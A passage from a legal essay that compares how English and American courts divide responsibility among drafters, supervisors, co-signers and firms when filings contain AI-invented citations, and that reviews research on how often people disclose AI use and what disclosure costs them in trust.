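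English judges have applied the same idea to a lawyer who knew nothing about the chatbot. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and an affiliate for £89.4 million. In spring 2025 Abid Hussain, the solicitor running his case, tried to overturn an order that had given the defendants more time to file evidence. Hussain and Al-Haroun each filed a witness statement that relied on legal authorities. The assistant to the judge, Mrs Justice Dias, listed 45 citations for her and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or had nothing to do with the application.

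Al-Haroun had gathered the citations himself, using public AI tools, search engines and websites, and had complete confidence in them. Hussain put them before the court without verifying them. Hussain's barrister told the judges that relying on a lay client's research was "the very last thing" any solicitor should do.

Two senior High Court judges heard the case in May 2025 alongside a housing case and decided both in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). They accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were false, so he could not be in contempt. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself, and an attempt to deceive her with it was bound to fail. But the judges called his conduct a "lamentable failure" to meet a basic requirement and referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which he had already reported himself.

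Cohen's lawyer had also filed a client's chatbot research without checking it, but Judge Furman imposed no sanction. The New York test had merged the question of whether a lawyer was honest with the question of whether he had done his job, and the English judges could separate them. Hussain's honesty protected him only from prison. His referral was the start of an investigation, though, and the regulator still had to decide whether he deserved a penalty.

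Hussain's side pointed out that a barrister had also read the documents and had advised against the application without mentioning that anything in them was fake. The judges declined to refer the barrister, who had not put the material before the court and had apparently played no further part after giving his advice. He and Hussain may have missed the same false cases, but only Hussain presented the documents to a judge.

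### The three people in *Ayinde*

In the housing case, Mr Ayinde wanted Haringey, a London council, to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised the case, and a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, handled the correspondence. They hired Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, who wrote and signed the legal grounds, citing five cases that did not exist.

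On February 4, 2025, the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. Amadigwe and the paralegal both asked Forey for copies that day. Two weeks later, after more searching, the council wrote again and said the cases did not exist. The paralegal kept asking Forey for the copies, which Forey repeatedly promised. In March, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the council's complaint and called the mistakes "cosmetic errors". Amadigwe approved it on condition that "I" and "me" were changed to "we". The paralegal made those changes and sent it.

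Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each towards its wasted costs. The two senior judges who later heard the case treated them differently.

Forey denied using AI for her research. In a second statement she said she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realising what they were, but she offered no evidence. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and then falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt. They still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and apparently out of her depth, and partly because the proceedings could not have examined the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her to her regulator.

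Amadigwe had not signed the grounds, and nothing suggested that he had meant to mislead anyone. The judges referred him because the council's letter had put him on notice and his response was inadequate. They also wanted the regulator to ask whether he had made sure Forey was competent to do the work. Their reasons did not include his failure to look up her citations before filing, though they did not claim to have given every reason. Ritchie had been stricter, holding that the whole legal team, including solicitors, must ensure that the grounds are correct.

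The judges found the paralegal "not at fault in any way". She had passed everything on to the two lawyers and had done as Amadigwe told her. Ritchie could not have known this, because the offending reply appeared to be the paralegal's own work. It emerged only after Ayinde waived the confidentiality of his communications with his lawyers, which exposed the centre's internal emails. If a client refuses such a waiver, a paralegal may be unable to prove that someone else wrote what she sent.

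In *Ayinde*, the judges held that the duty to check applies to lawyers who use AI themselves and to lawyers who rely on others who have used it, just as it applies to lawyers who rely on a trainee. They then looked at what each person's role required and what each had learned along the way, so the English approach does not depend on the signature alone.

### Whether a supervisor is more to blame than the drafter

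In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which they decided in November 2025, immigration judges held that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations "is likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who misses their own. They thus rejected the idea that the person who pasted in the chatbot's output carries the most blame.

Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor, was responsible for professional compliance at his firm. He let his brother, whom he first called a trainee and later a "very junior caseworker", write twenty pages of grounds for an immigration case. Four of the authorities cited in the grounds were false, and Rasheed did not check them before the firm filed them. His name was beside the statement of truth on the claim form, although he said another member of staff had filled in the form and signed for him.

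The judges wrote that it was "neither here nor there" whether a hapless trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors, because the lawyer in charge must make sure someone finds them. They blamed supervisors more than lawyers who miss their own errors because both fail the tribunal, the public and their client, but supervisors also fail to help a junior develop.

That reason is about training, and it seems too weak to support a general ranking. A better reason is that supervisors usually have more experience and can order a check that the junior may not think of. But the drafter knows that a chatbot supplied the cases, and so has a warning that the supervisor lacks. A supervisor who reads hundreds of drafts and misses one invented case does not seem worse than a drafter who never opened the nine cases in a single brief. The tribunal wrote "likely", which allows for such exceptions. Rasheed, however,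 was not a careful supervisor. He had not warned his staff about AI research, could not say how many other cases his brother had worked on, and gave answers about the firm's records that the judges found unsatisfactory. They referred him to the regulator despite his unblemished fifteen-year record.

The tribunal's other case supports the idea that origin is a poor basis for responsibility. Tahir Mohammed, who ran an immigration practice, had cited a nonexistent decision called *Horleston*. He first denied "unequivocally" that AI had written any of his document. After checking his browsing history, he guessed that he had accidentally clicked on the AI mode of a Google search. When the judges tried Google's AI, it named several different panels of judges as having decided *Horleston*. If lawyers can be unsure whether they used AI, a rule that depends on knowing a text's origin will often be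 impossible to apply reliably.

### Co-signers in American courts

A lawyer from another state can appear in a US federal court for a single case, but many courts require a local lawyer to take part. *Local Rule 83.5* of the federal district court in Delaware requires the out-of-state lawyer to work with a member of the court's bar, who files the papers. Both lawyers therefore vouch for the brief, though often only one of them wrote it.

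In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi dealt with two such pairs of lawyers. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees, and both sides filed briefs citing cases that did not exist. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had drafted hers with an AI program. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used a research tool built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Their local co-counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, did not know about the AI and had not checked the briefs that carried their signatures.

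Aycock found that all four had broken Rule 11, because where she sits good faith is no defence even when the judge starts the proceedings. She found that Wilson and Williams had acted in bad faith, which also allowed her to use the court's inherent power against them. She called Ridgeway "negligent and careless but not purposeful" and in substance found the same of McClinton. She fined these two less, but she removed them from the case and referred all four to their bars for discipline. In New York, a judge who starts the proceedings must find bad faith, so Ridgeway and McClinton, the two local lawyers, would probably have avoided both the fines and removal from the case.

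Ridgeway discussed the substance of each draft with Wilson, and after the judge's order she audited every paper filed for Withers in the case. McClinton, by contrast, had let Williams add his signature to papers he had not read, and did not know that she was filing these two papers. Each paid a $1,000 fine. Aycock credited both with candour and with reporting themselves to the Mississippi Bar. But if the fine measures the care a signer took, it is hard to see why the amounts are the same.

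In *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026), a federal judge fined the lawyer who co-signed a brief more than the lawyer who drafted it. The brief, filed for the city of New Orleans, asked Judge Carl Barbier of the Eastern District of Louisiana to dismiss a man's civil rights claims and cited nine cases that did not exist. Jalen Harris, a lawyer in the office since 2024, had used a legal database and then ChatGPT. His supervisor, James Roquemore, who had about thirty years' experience, reviewed the brief and rewrote other parts of it. He did not ask about the nine cases, although they appeared in oddly formatted bullet points. Barbier fined Harris $250 and Roquemore $1,000, citing Roquemore's rank and experience.

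| Case | Lawyer | Part in the brief | Knowledge of the AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Withers*, June 2026 | Kathleen Wilson | Drafted and signed | Used it herself | $2,500 and a two-year ban from the court |
| | Kathryn Williams | Drafted and signed | Used it herself | $3,500 and a two-year ban from the court |
| | Shauncey Ridgeway, local counsel | Signed without checking citations | None | $1,000 and removal from the case |
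| | Mark McClinton, local counsel | Let Williams sign for him | None | $1,000 and removal from the case |
| *Gentry*, March 2026 | Jalen Harris | Drafted and signed | Used it himself | $250 |
| | James Roquemore, supervisor | Revised and signed | No finding that he knew | $1,000 |
| | Corwin St. Raymond, chief deputy | Signed | No finding that he knew | An admonishment, no fine |
| | Charline Gipson, City Attorney | Name in the signature block | No finding that she knew | Nothing |
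| Delaware federal case, November 2026 | Two lawyers | Breached conduct rules over the brief | Not reported | Sanctions of $3,000 |
| | Local counsel | Received the brief at the last minute | Not reported | Nothing |

Barbier and the Upper Tribunal held the supervisor more responsible than the drafter, while Aycock held the drafters more responsible than their co-signers. The relationship between the lawyers may explain the difference. Harris worked under Roquemore, who could have sent the brief back. Wilson ran her own firm and Williams was a partner in hers, so neither was a beginner whom local counsel had failed to train. Aycock still held local lawyers responsible for overseeing visiting lawyers, and called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". But overseeing an experienced colleague is a weaker duty than training a junior, and the co-signers' smaller fines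 seem to reflect that.

The Delaware case is harder to reconcile with *Withers*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. Local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and he was not fined.

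Judge Mark Kearney of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had reached a similar result in January 2026. He found both lawyers in breach over at least eight false citations but fined only the New York co-counsel who drafted the filing, who had to pay $4,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The local lawyer had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that Kearney gave him credit for promptly admitting the error, taking a course and changing his practice.

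Ridgeway and McClinton also admitted their fault promptly, and they still paid. The difference seems to depend on the judge, but all of these judges found that local counsel had broken a rule, whatever the penalty. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition, $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026) explains that in a Kansas patent case, Judge Julie Robinson also held the partners and local counsel of the lawyer who used ChatGPT responsible. In September 2026 the District of Columbia's highest local court struck out a bank's brief over four nonexistent cases. It held that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility", but said its power to impose sanctions was unclear, according to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*. Judges mostly agree, then, that not knowing about the AI does not excuse a signer,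 but they mostly treat it as a reason to order a smaller payment.

Judges sometimes describe the duty more strongly than this. Aycock quoted another judge who called the signer's obligation "absolute", which sounds like strict responsibility. But Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and Ridgeway, McClinton and Roquemore had made no inquiry into the citations, so ordinary negligence explains all of their fines. None of these courts decided what should happen to a signer who looks up all nine decisions in a database that wrongly lists two fake ones as real.

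### After the first warning

In *Ayinde*, the council's letters made Amadigwe's position much worse, although he had signed nothing. They also made checking easier. Instead of searching for every authority in the grounds, he could look up five named cases on the National Archives' free website of judgments. He asked Forey for the cases on the same day, but she was the person whose work the council had questioned, and he went on relying on her after she failed to produce them. LoDuca had made the same mistake in *Mata*, when he passed the judge's order for copies to the colleague who had found the cases.

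Pinsent Masons, a large commercial firm, ran into similar trouble in 2026. An insolvency judge had asked it what power a court had to release liquidators from their duties. The firm's reply quoted a rule, but the judge could not find the quoted words anywhere. A junior associate had taken them from an AI tool without checking them or telling the supervisors about the tool, and the supervisors did not check them either. When the court asked where the words came from, the firm wrote that they were only a summary of the rules. A similar failure to disclose AI use also mattered in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025).

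Judge Mullen thought the junior had been careless, not dishonest. He indicated that if the firm had explained what had happened and apologised, he might have treated it as a regrettable error and left the firm to bear the costs, according to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File*. Instead, the explanation in the second letter was a further misleading statement, and he left the matter for the Solicitors Regulation Authority to investigate. In *Leiske*, too, Will thought the lawyer's response had made things worse. The lawyer had corrected the brief by deleting quotation marks but had left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

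Once someone has pointed out the false citations, people who would punish signers only if they knew and people who would punish any unchecked signature mostly agree. A lawyer who keeps defending a cited case without looking it up is by then at least reckless. Wilson is an extreme example. In March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock, she filed two more documents citing nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. Aycock could not count this towards the penalty but concluded that the apology had been insincere.

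Judges increasingly treat the publicity about chatbots as a general warning. Wilson told Aycock that she had not known what a hallucinated case was, and Aycock did not believe her. The federal appeals court above Aycock had already written that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". That reasoning does not by itself cover an intermediary who knows about chatbots but has no idea that one wrote the draft. The Upper Tribunal addressed that case when Rasheed said that his staff had no means of using AI, and the judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to it. If so, a supervisor has reason to suspect any draft, and not knowing about a particular chatbot is a weak excuse.

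### Overstretched offices

The duty to check is a heavier burden on a small office than on a large one. Haringey Law Centre had few staff, little public money and many cases, and it relied on specialist barristers to know the law. It had never checked their citations, because it had not occurred to anyone there that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. There is some justification for this, since a charity pays a barrister for expertise it lacks and would pay for the same work twice if it had to redo the research.

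The judges in *Ayinde* accepted that the centre did important work for vulnerable people on limited resources, but said this made professional standards more important. They added that legal aid had paid for both the solicitors and the barrister. Nor did they accept as an excuse Forey's complaint that her chambers lacked textbooks and subscriptions, since she could have searched the National Archives website or used the library of her Inn of Court, the professional body she belonged to. Rasheed said that his mother's illness had distracted him, but the Upper Tribunal noted that the medical evidence concerned August, while his firm had filed the grounds in June. Mullen accepted that Pinsent Masons had been working under pressure but held that this did not excuse a failure to check.

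These replies are convincing about checking that a case exists. Looking up five names is free and takes minutes, which any office can spare. The replies are less convincing about the rest of the check. Of the 45 citations in *Al-Haroun*, 27 were to real cases, but many of those did not contain the quoted words or support the argument, and finding that out meant reading them. An office that must do this for every brief a barrister sends will take on fewer clients, and the people it turns away may write their own grounds with a chatbot.

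Some of the burden comes from requiring everyone to check everything. If two lawyers and a supervisor must each read the same nine cases, two of them are repeating work. Defenders of the signature rule can answer that relying on someone else to check has already failed. David Schwartz thought that Perry had done the research, and Amadigwe thought that Forey had. Each assumed that someone more expert had checked, and nobody had. The local lawyer in Pennsylvania agreed on a workable compromise with his co-counsel. He now receives all drafts at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a list of authorities and a copy of each. He still has to review the authorities but no longer has to find them, and requiring copies makes it hard for an invented case to go unnoticed.

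Law firms complicate this because an individual signs but the firm controls the resources. Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, the firm is jointly responsible unless circumstances are exceptional, and in *Leiske* Will ordered both the large Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger and its partner to explain themselves. She fined the partner $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the partner chaired its AI subcommittee, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Large firms can afford policies and training, but a charity like the law centre usually cannot. If training protects the organisation, the signature rule will weigh more heavily on small offices even when they are no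 more careless than large firms.

### Blameless staff

A rule based only on names would treat some people badly. The paralegal in *Ayinde* had sent an email that someone else wrote. Charline Gipson became New Orleans City Attorney three days before her office filed the brief in *Gentry*. She had no part in the case, and her name was in the signature block because of her job. Barbier summoned her to find out what her office would do about AI, and ordered nothing against her.

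In both cases, the judges avoided injustice by examining what the person had done, not just whose name appeared. That required evidence, including internal emails in *Ayinde*, and gave up the certainty that makes a signature rule attractive. Defenders of the rule can limit these problems by counting a signature only when the person made it or allowed someone else to make it. McClinton's would count, because he had agreed to let Williams sign for him and did not claim otherwise. Rasheed's would too if, as seems likely, his staff routinely signed with his permission. Gipson's would not, on the facts that Barbier found.

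The rule can also be too narrow. Rasheed's brother wrote the false grounds, signed nothing that the tribunal relied on and faced no order. Rule 11, which applies in American federal courts, is broader because it lets judges sanction any lawyer, firm or party "responsible for the violation", whether or not they signed.

Clients suffer as well, and they usually have no means of checking their lawyers' work. When Aycock removed all four lawyers in *Withers*, she acknowledged that this left both sides without representation but held that the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed any hardship. Withers had until August 7, 2026 to find a new lawyer or tell her that he would represent himself, or she would dismiss his claim. Withers is himself a lawyer, but the people of Aberdeen, whose city had to hire new counsel, had no say in who signed its briefs. The fines held Ridgeway and McClinton responsible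 for what they signed, but removing them from the case also penalized people who had signed nothing.

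## The view that the person who hid the AI use is at fault

In *Withers*, Ridgeway and McClinton paid fines over briefs that their co-counsel, Wilson and Williams, had prepared with AI. Ridgeway and McClinton might not have detected the AI use even by reading closely, but Wilson and Williams could have disclosed it in one sentence. People who blame concealment would hold Wilson and Williams responsible for their co-signers' ignorance as well as for their own carelessness. They argue that an intermediary can weigh only a risk they know about, while the originator knows where the text came from and can easily say so. They conclude that the originator's main duty is to tell the next person in the chain.

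This view fits how people decide what to check. David Schwartz said he would have researched the citations in *Cohen* if he had known that they came from his client. If that is true, silence about the source prevented a check. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) similarly argues that undisclosed inappropriate use of a language model in science should be treated as misconduct, just like undisclosed ghostwriting.

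Rules that require the presenter to declare AI use also depend on this duty, because a partner who does not know about the chatbot will fill in the court's form honestly but incorrectly.

### Acting through someone who does not know

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone innocent, whom lawyers call an innocent agent. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old child gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the dose herself. Under the Model Penal Code, people answer for conduct that they cause an innocent person to engage in, if they have the state of mind the offence requires.

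Under that proviso, the originator must still have a guilty mind, even though the doctrine attributes the act to them. If the junior lawyer knows that two of the nine decisions are invented and lets the partner file them, the law can treat the junior as having filed the brief, and the partner's innocence is no defence for the junior. If the junior believes the chatbot, neither of them is guilty of knowingly filing false cases. Hiding the chatbot does not change that, because the junior could be embarrassed about using it and still believe the cases are real.

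The doctrine works better when the rule is about origin. Some US judges require lawyers to certify whether they used AI to draft a filing. A junior who hides their use of a chatbot and lets the partner certify that no AI was used has knowingly caused a false statement to the court, even if all nine cases are real.

### Deceit and careless statements

Private law concerns who should pay for a loss. American judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. Under the Restatement, deceit requires a false statement that the speaker intends or expects someone to rely on. The speaker must also know that the statement is false, be less confident in it than they claim, or know that they lack the basis they state or imply for it.

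An originator is most likely to meet the last of these. A junior who emails nine citations to a partner as research implies that somebody found and read the cases. If the junior knows that nobody did, sincerely trusting the chatbot may not be a defence.

Staying silent about using a chatbot is harder to treat as deceit than lying about it, because silence is not ordinarily a false statement. The law makes exceptions for half-truths and relationships of trust. Employees have a clearer duty to disclose, because under the law of agency they should pass on facts that they have reason to know their employer would want. This duty applies more readily between a junior and a partner than between two firms working as equals.

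Negligent misrepresentation is easier to prove than deceit because it does not require dishonesty. People who supply information in the course of their business, for others to use in theirs, must take reasonable care in obtaining and communicating it. An originator who honestly trusted a chatbot can therefore be liable. But the recipient must have been justified in relying on the information, and their own carelessness can defeat the claim. In deceit, the recipient can generally rely on a statement of fact without investigating, unless it is obviously false. So a partner who skips the citation check has a much better claim against a junior who lied than against one who was careless.

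Both torts compensate people for losses from relying on a statement. The opposing lawyers who searched for the two decisions did not rely on them, so they could recover their costs only under the court's own rules. Tort law can still divide the loss among the people in the chain.

### The outline in *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master (an outside official) to manage disputes over evidence. In April 2025 he asked for short briefs on whether he should privately inspect documents that State Farm was withholding.

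Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George who was busy preparing for a trial, emailed an outline of the argument to two K&L Gates lawyers. He had compiled it with the AI features of two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and with Google's chatbot Gemini, but he did not mention these tools.

Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft. He verified the cases he found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and assumed that someone there had already checked them. His colleague Ryan Keech commented on the draft and did not doubt the citations either. Copeland then signed the brief, assuming that someone had done a full citation check.

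K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such AI tools until they had completed training on them. Neither Vahedy nor Keech had access, but they received the output by email.

Wilner found some of the authorities persuasive and looked them up. One decision did not appear to exist, and a long quotation was not in the real case the brief cited for it. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version without those two errors, and Vahedy wrote that they had been included inadvertently. The new version still contained about half a dozen other errors. Wilner learned that AI had been used only after he ordered sworn explanations. By his count, about nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

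He identified three faults: the undisclosed use of AI for the first draft, the failure to check the citations, and the filing of a corrected brief that still had errors and did not mention the AI. He thought the last was perhaps the worst. He held that together these were reckless conduct with the improper purpose of influencing his decision, which the federal appeals court for California treats as equivalent to bad faith.

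Wilner disregarded the briefs and refused Lacey the documents she had asked for. He ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, with $26,100 covering his own fees, which State Farm had advanced, and $5,000 going towards its lawyers' costs. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either. He did not penalise the individual lawyers, because their admissions had been full and sincere.

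Wilner accepted part of the argument about concealment, writing that sending the material without disclosing its origin had put the K&L Gates lawyers "in harm's way". Copeland agreed, and ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* quotes his sworn statement that the problem "began with me". But Wilner noted that the K&L Gates lawyers had never asked Copeland about the material's origin.

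### The same facts under the four views

| Who should answer | Copeland and Ellis George | K&L Gates and its lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who knew | Probably nobody, since Copeland believed the citations were accurate | Nobody for the first brief, and a closer question for the second |
| Whoever signed | Copeland, who signed | Perhaps the firm, whose name was on the brief, but not Vahedy or Keech personally |
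| Whoever hid the AI use | Copeland, for the first brief and much of the second | Nobody for the first brief, and a smaller share for the second |
| Toolmakers and institutions | The firm, and possibly the vendors | The firm, for having no check on research from outside |

Under the first view, the lawyers would probably not have been punished, although Lacey would still have had to withdraw the brief. Wilner found bad faith only by considering several people's conduct together. Copeland knew about the AI but thought his notes were accurate, while Vahedy and Keech did not know about the AI or the errors.

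The signature view and the concealment view both hold Copeland responsible, because he sent out the outline and the brief based on it came back to him to sign. They differ over K&L Gates, where Vahedy wrote most of the brief without signing it. A rule based only on signatures would not hold him responsible, even though he did not check the outline's citations. The concealment view excuses him until Wilner's email gave him a specific reason to doubt the outline. He then checked only the replacements for the two citations that Wilner had questioned.

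Holding a toolmaker responsible would have been difficult on this evidence, because Copeland could not say which tool had produced the errors or whether he had introduced some himself when copying his notes.

The case supports the concealment view less than it first appears to. Telling Vahedy where the citations came from might well have led to a check. But Copeland, the one lawyer who knew, did not check them himself, although he had read the California bar's guidance on AI, which warns of inaccuracy. Making concealment the main fault would also encourage firms to treat a warning as a substitute for checking. If Copeland had written "AI-assisted" at the top of the outline and nobody had opened the cases, Wilner would have received the same brief.

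### How often people disclose

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from scientific publishing, where authors make declarations to a journal and researchers can count them. It shows how authors respond when explicitly asked, but colleagues sharing a draft often don't ask each other.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals. About 70% had AI policies, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that papers with signs of AI use still outnumbered papers that disclosed it by roughly 40 to one. AI use grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. Their method estimates use across groups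 of papers and cannot separate light polishing from wholesale drafting, so some authors may not have disclosed AI help because they thought it trivial.

Asking every author directly produces more disclosures, but still few. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, asked everyone who submitted a manuscript whether they had used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) declared it, with the rate rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports disclosure in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to 49 journals of the BMJ Group, which made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. Surveys at the time put AI use among researchers at 50% to 76%, though they asked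 about research in general and not about one manuscript.

The American Association for Cancer Research is a closer comparison because it ran a detector on its own submissions. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale reported AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024, while the same tool flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required disclosure, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

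Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. ICLR had encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use. That section and the field's comfort with AI tools may both have increased disclosure, but the study cannot show how much each contributed.

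Whether people are to blame for hiding AI use depends partly on why they didn't disclose it. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a survey in which 75 of 110 eating disorder researchers who used AI had never disclosed it. Of those, 60% thought the use too minor to mention and 56% thought disclosure unnecessary, while only 16% worried about how it would look. People may understate embarrassment in a survey, but most of these answers describe an omission rather than deliberate concealment. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, described in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% had not done so but were willing to.

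Employees seem more inclined to conceal their AI use. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* cites a survey of over 48,000 employees worldwide in which 57% disguised theirs. Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 people in consulting and professional services in Türkiye. Those who feared seeming less competent were more likely to hide AI use, and those whose employer provided adequate official tools were less likely to. This second survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether these conditions came before the concealment.

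### What honesty costs

The fear that disclosing AI use reduces trust has some basis. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, comparing trust in people and companies that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor had graded with AI, by 18% among investors in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers who disclosed it. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. *The transparency dilemma*, the researchers' abstract, reports that making disclosure mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust either, but that the loss was smaller among people who liked technology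 and thought AI accurate.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, also ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others did. Observers judged them more harshly than they judged people who had asked a colleague for help, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* (Fuqua School of Business). A junior employee who says a colleague helped is therefore judged less harshly than one who says a chatbot did, even if the colleague used the same chatbot.

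In the Arizona experiments, trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. That gives people a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a junior would lose ten points of a partner's good opinion by admitting AI use and twenty by being exposed. The junior then does better on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure is below one half. Judges who sanction concealment make exposure worse, while a partner who does not think less of a junior for using AI makes it easier to be honest. The partner's attitude may matter more inside a firm, where a false case can come to light but the use of AI in an accurate draft probably won't.

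Other studies have found smaller penalties, or none. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label made no significant difference to how accurate or credible readers found a piece of content. Mohapatra and Pruthi report that in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text, and a disclosure settled the question and raised trust. Readers found abstracts written by a person and edited by a model the clearest, and trusted fully machine-written ones least. These two experiments tested reactions to a text. The Arizona and Duke experiments tested reactions to the person using the AI, which is closer to the situation of a junior reporting to a partner. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), no study has yet tested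 whether an AI-use statement by itself changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

The concealment view depends on people checking work more carefully when they learn that AI was used, and there is less evidence on that than on whether they trust the work differently. In an experiment on scientific abstracts, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants who were willing to use AI themselves edited an AI-written abstract less when they knew that AI had written it. Editing an abstract is different from looking up a citation, but the result suggests that disclosure may not always make readers more careful. A partner who likes chatbots may trust work more after hearing that it was AI-assisted.

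### When the originator does not know either

A duty to disclose AI use applies only to originators who know they have used it. Cohen thought he was using a search engine. Tahir Mohammed, the immigration practitioner, could only guess afterwards how AI had got into his document. Originators will use AI unknowingly more often as vendors build text generation into ordinary software.

People who hold this view could extend the duty to originators who should have known that they were using AI. That would cover Cohen, given the publicity about chatbots in 2023. But the originator would then be at fault for negligence rather than concealment, as is the partner who didn't look up the cases. The view would lose much of its appeal, which is that it separates someone who withheld a fact from someone who did not have it.

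### What to tell the next person

People also learn less from disclosure as AI use becomes normal. If a partner already assumes that nine drafts in ten involve a chatbot, they learn much less from hearing that this one did than if they had assumed one in ten, and a sensible partner in that position would have checked the draft anyway. Readers of biomedical papers may already be near that point, given how many new papers show signs of a language model's help.

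Mohapatra and Pruthi found that many disclosure statements were already routine. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, which the 109 computer scientists they surveyed thought rarely needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the same people thought most needed disclosing. The same statement appeared in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions.

Several researchers would therefore have authors say what the AI did, not just that they used it. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, objects that yes-or-no statements treat help with grammar the same as help with interpreting data, and would scale disclosure to the risk. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) recommends describing the AI's function, for example that it produced the first draft. Mohapatra and Pruthi offer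 a template in which authors also say how they checked the output and accept responsibility for it. But authors can copy that kind of statement too, and the statement that appeared in 95 submissions described the AI's tasks in detail and accepted full responsibility.

For false citations, the most useful thing an originator can disclose is whether anyone has opened the cases. Originators know this even if they don't know whether the tool they used was a chatbot or a search engine, and the answer stays informative however common AI becomes. If Copeland had written that he had not read the authorities in his outline, Vahedy would have had a reason to look them up, whether they came from Gemini, CoCounsel or a trainee. Attaching a copy of each decision would be better still, because an originator cannot do that for a case that does not exist.

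This works only when the concern is accuracy. A client or employer who cares who did the work still needs to know about the chatbot, and the person who used it may be the only one who can tell them.

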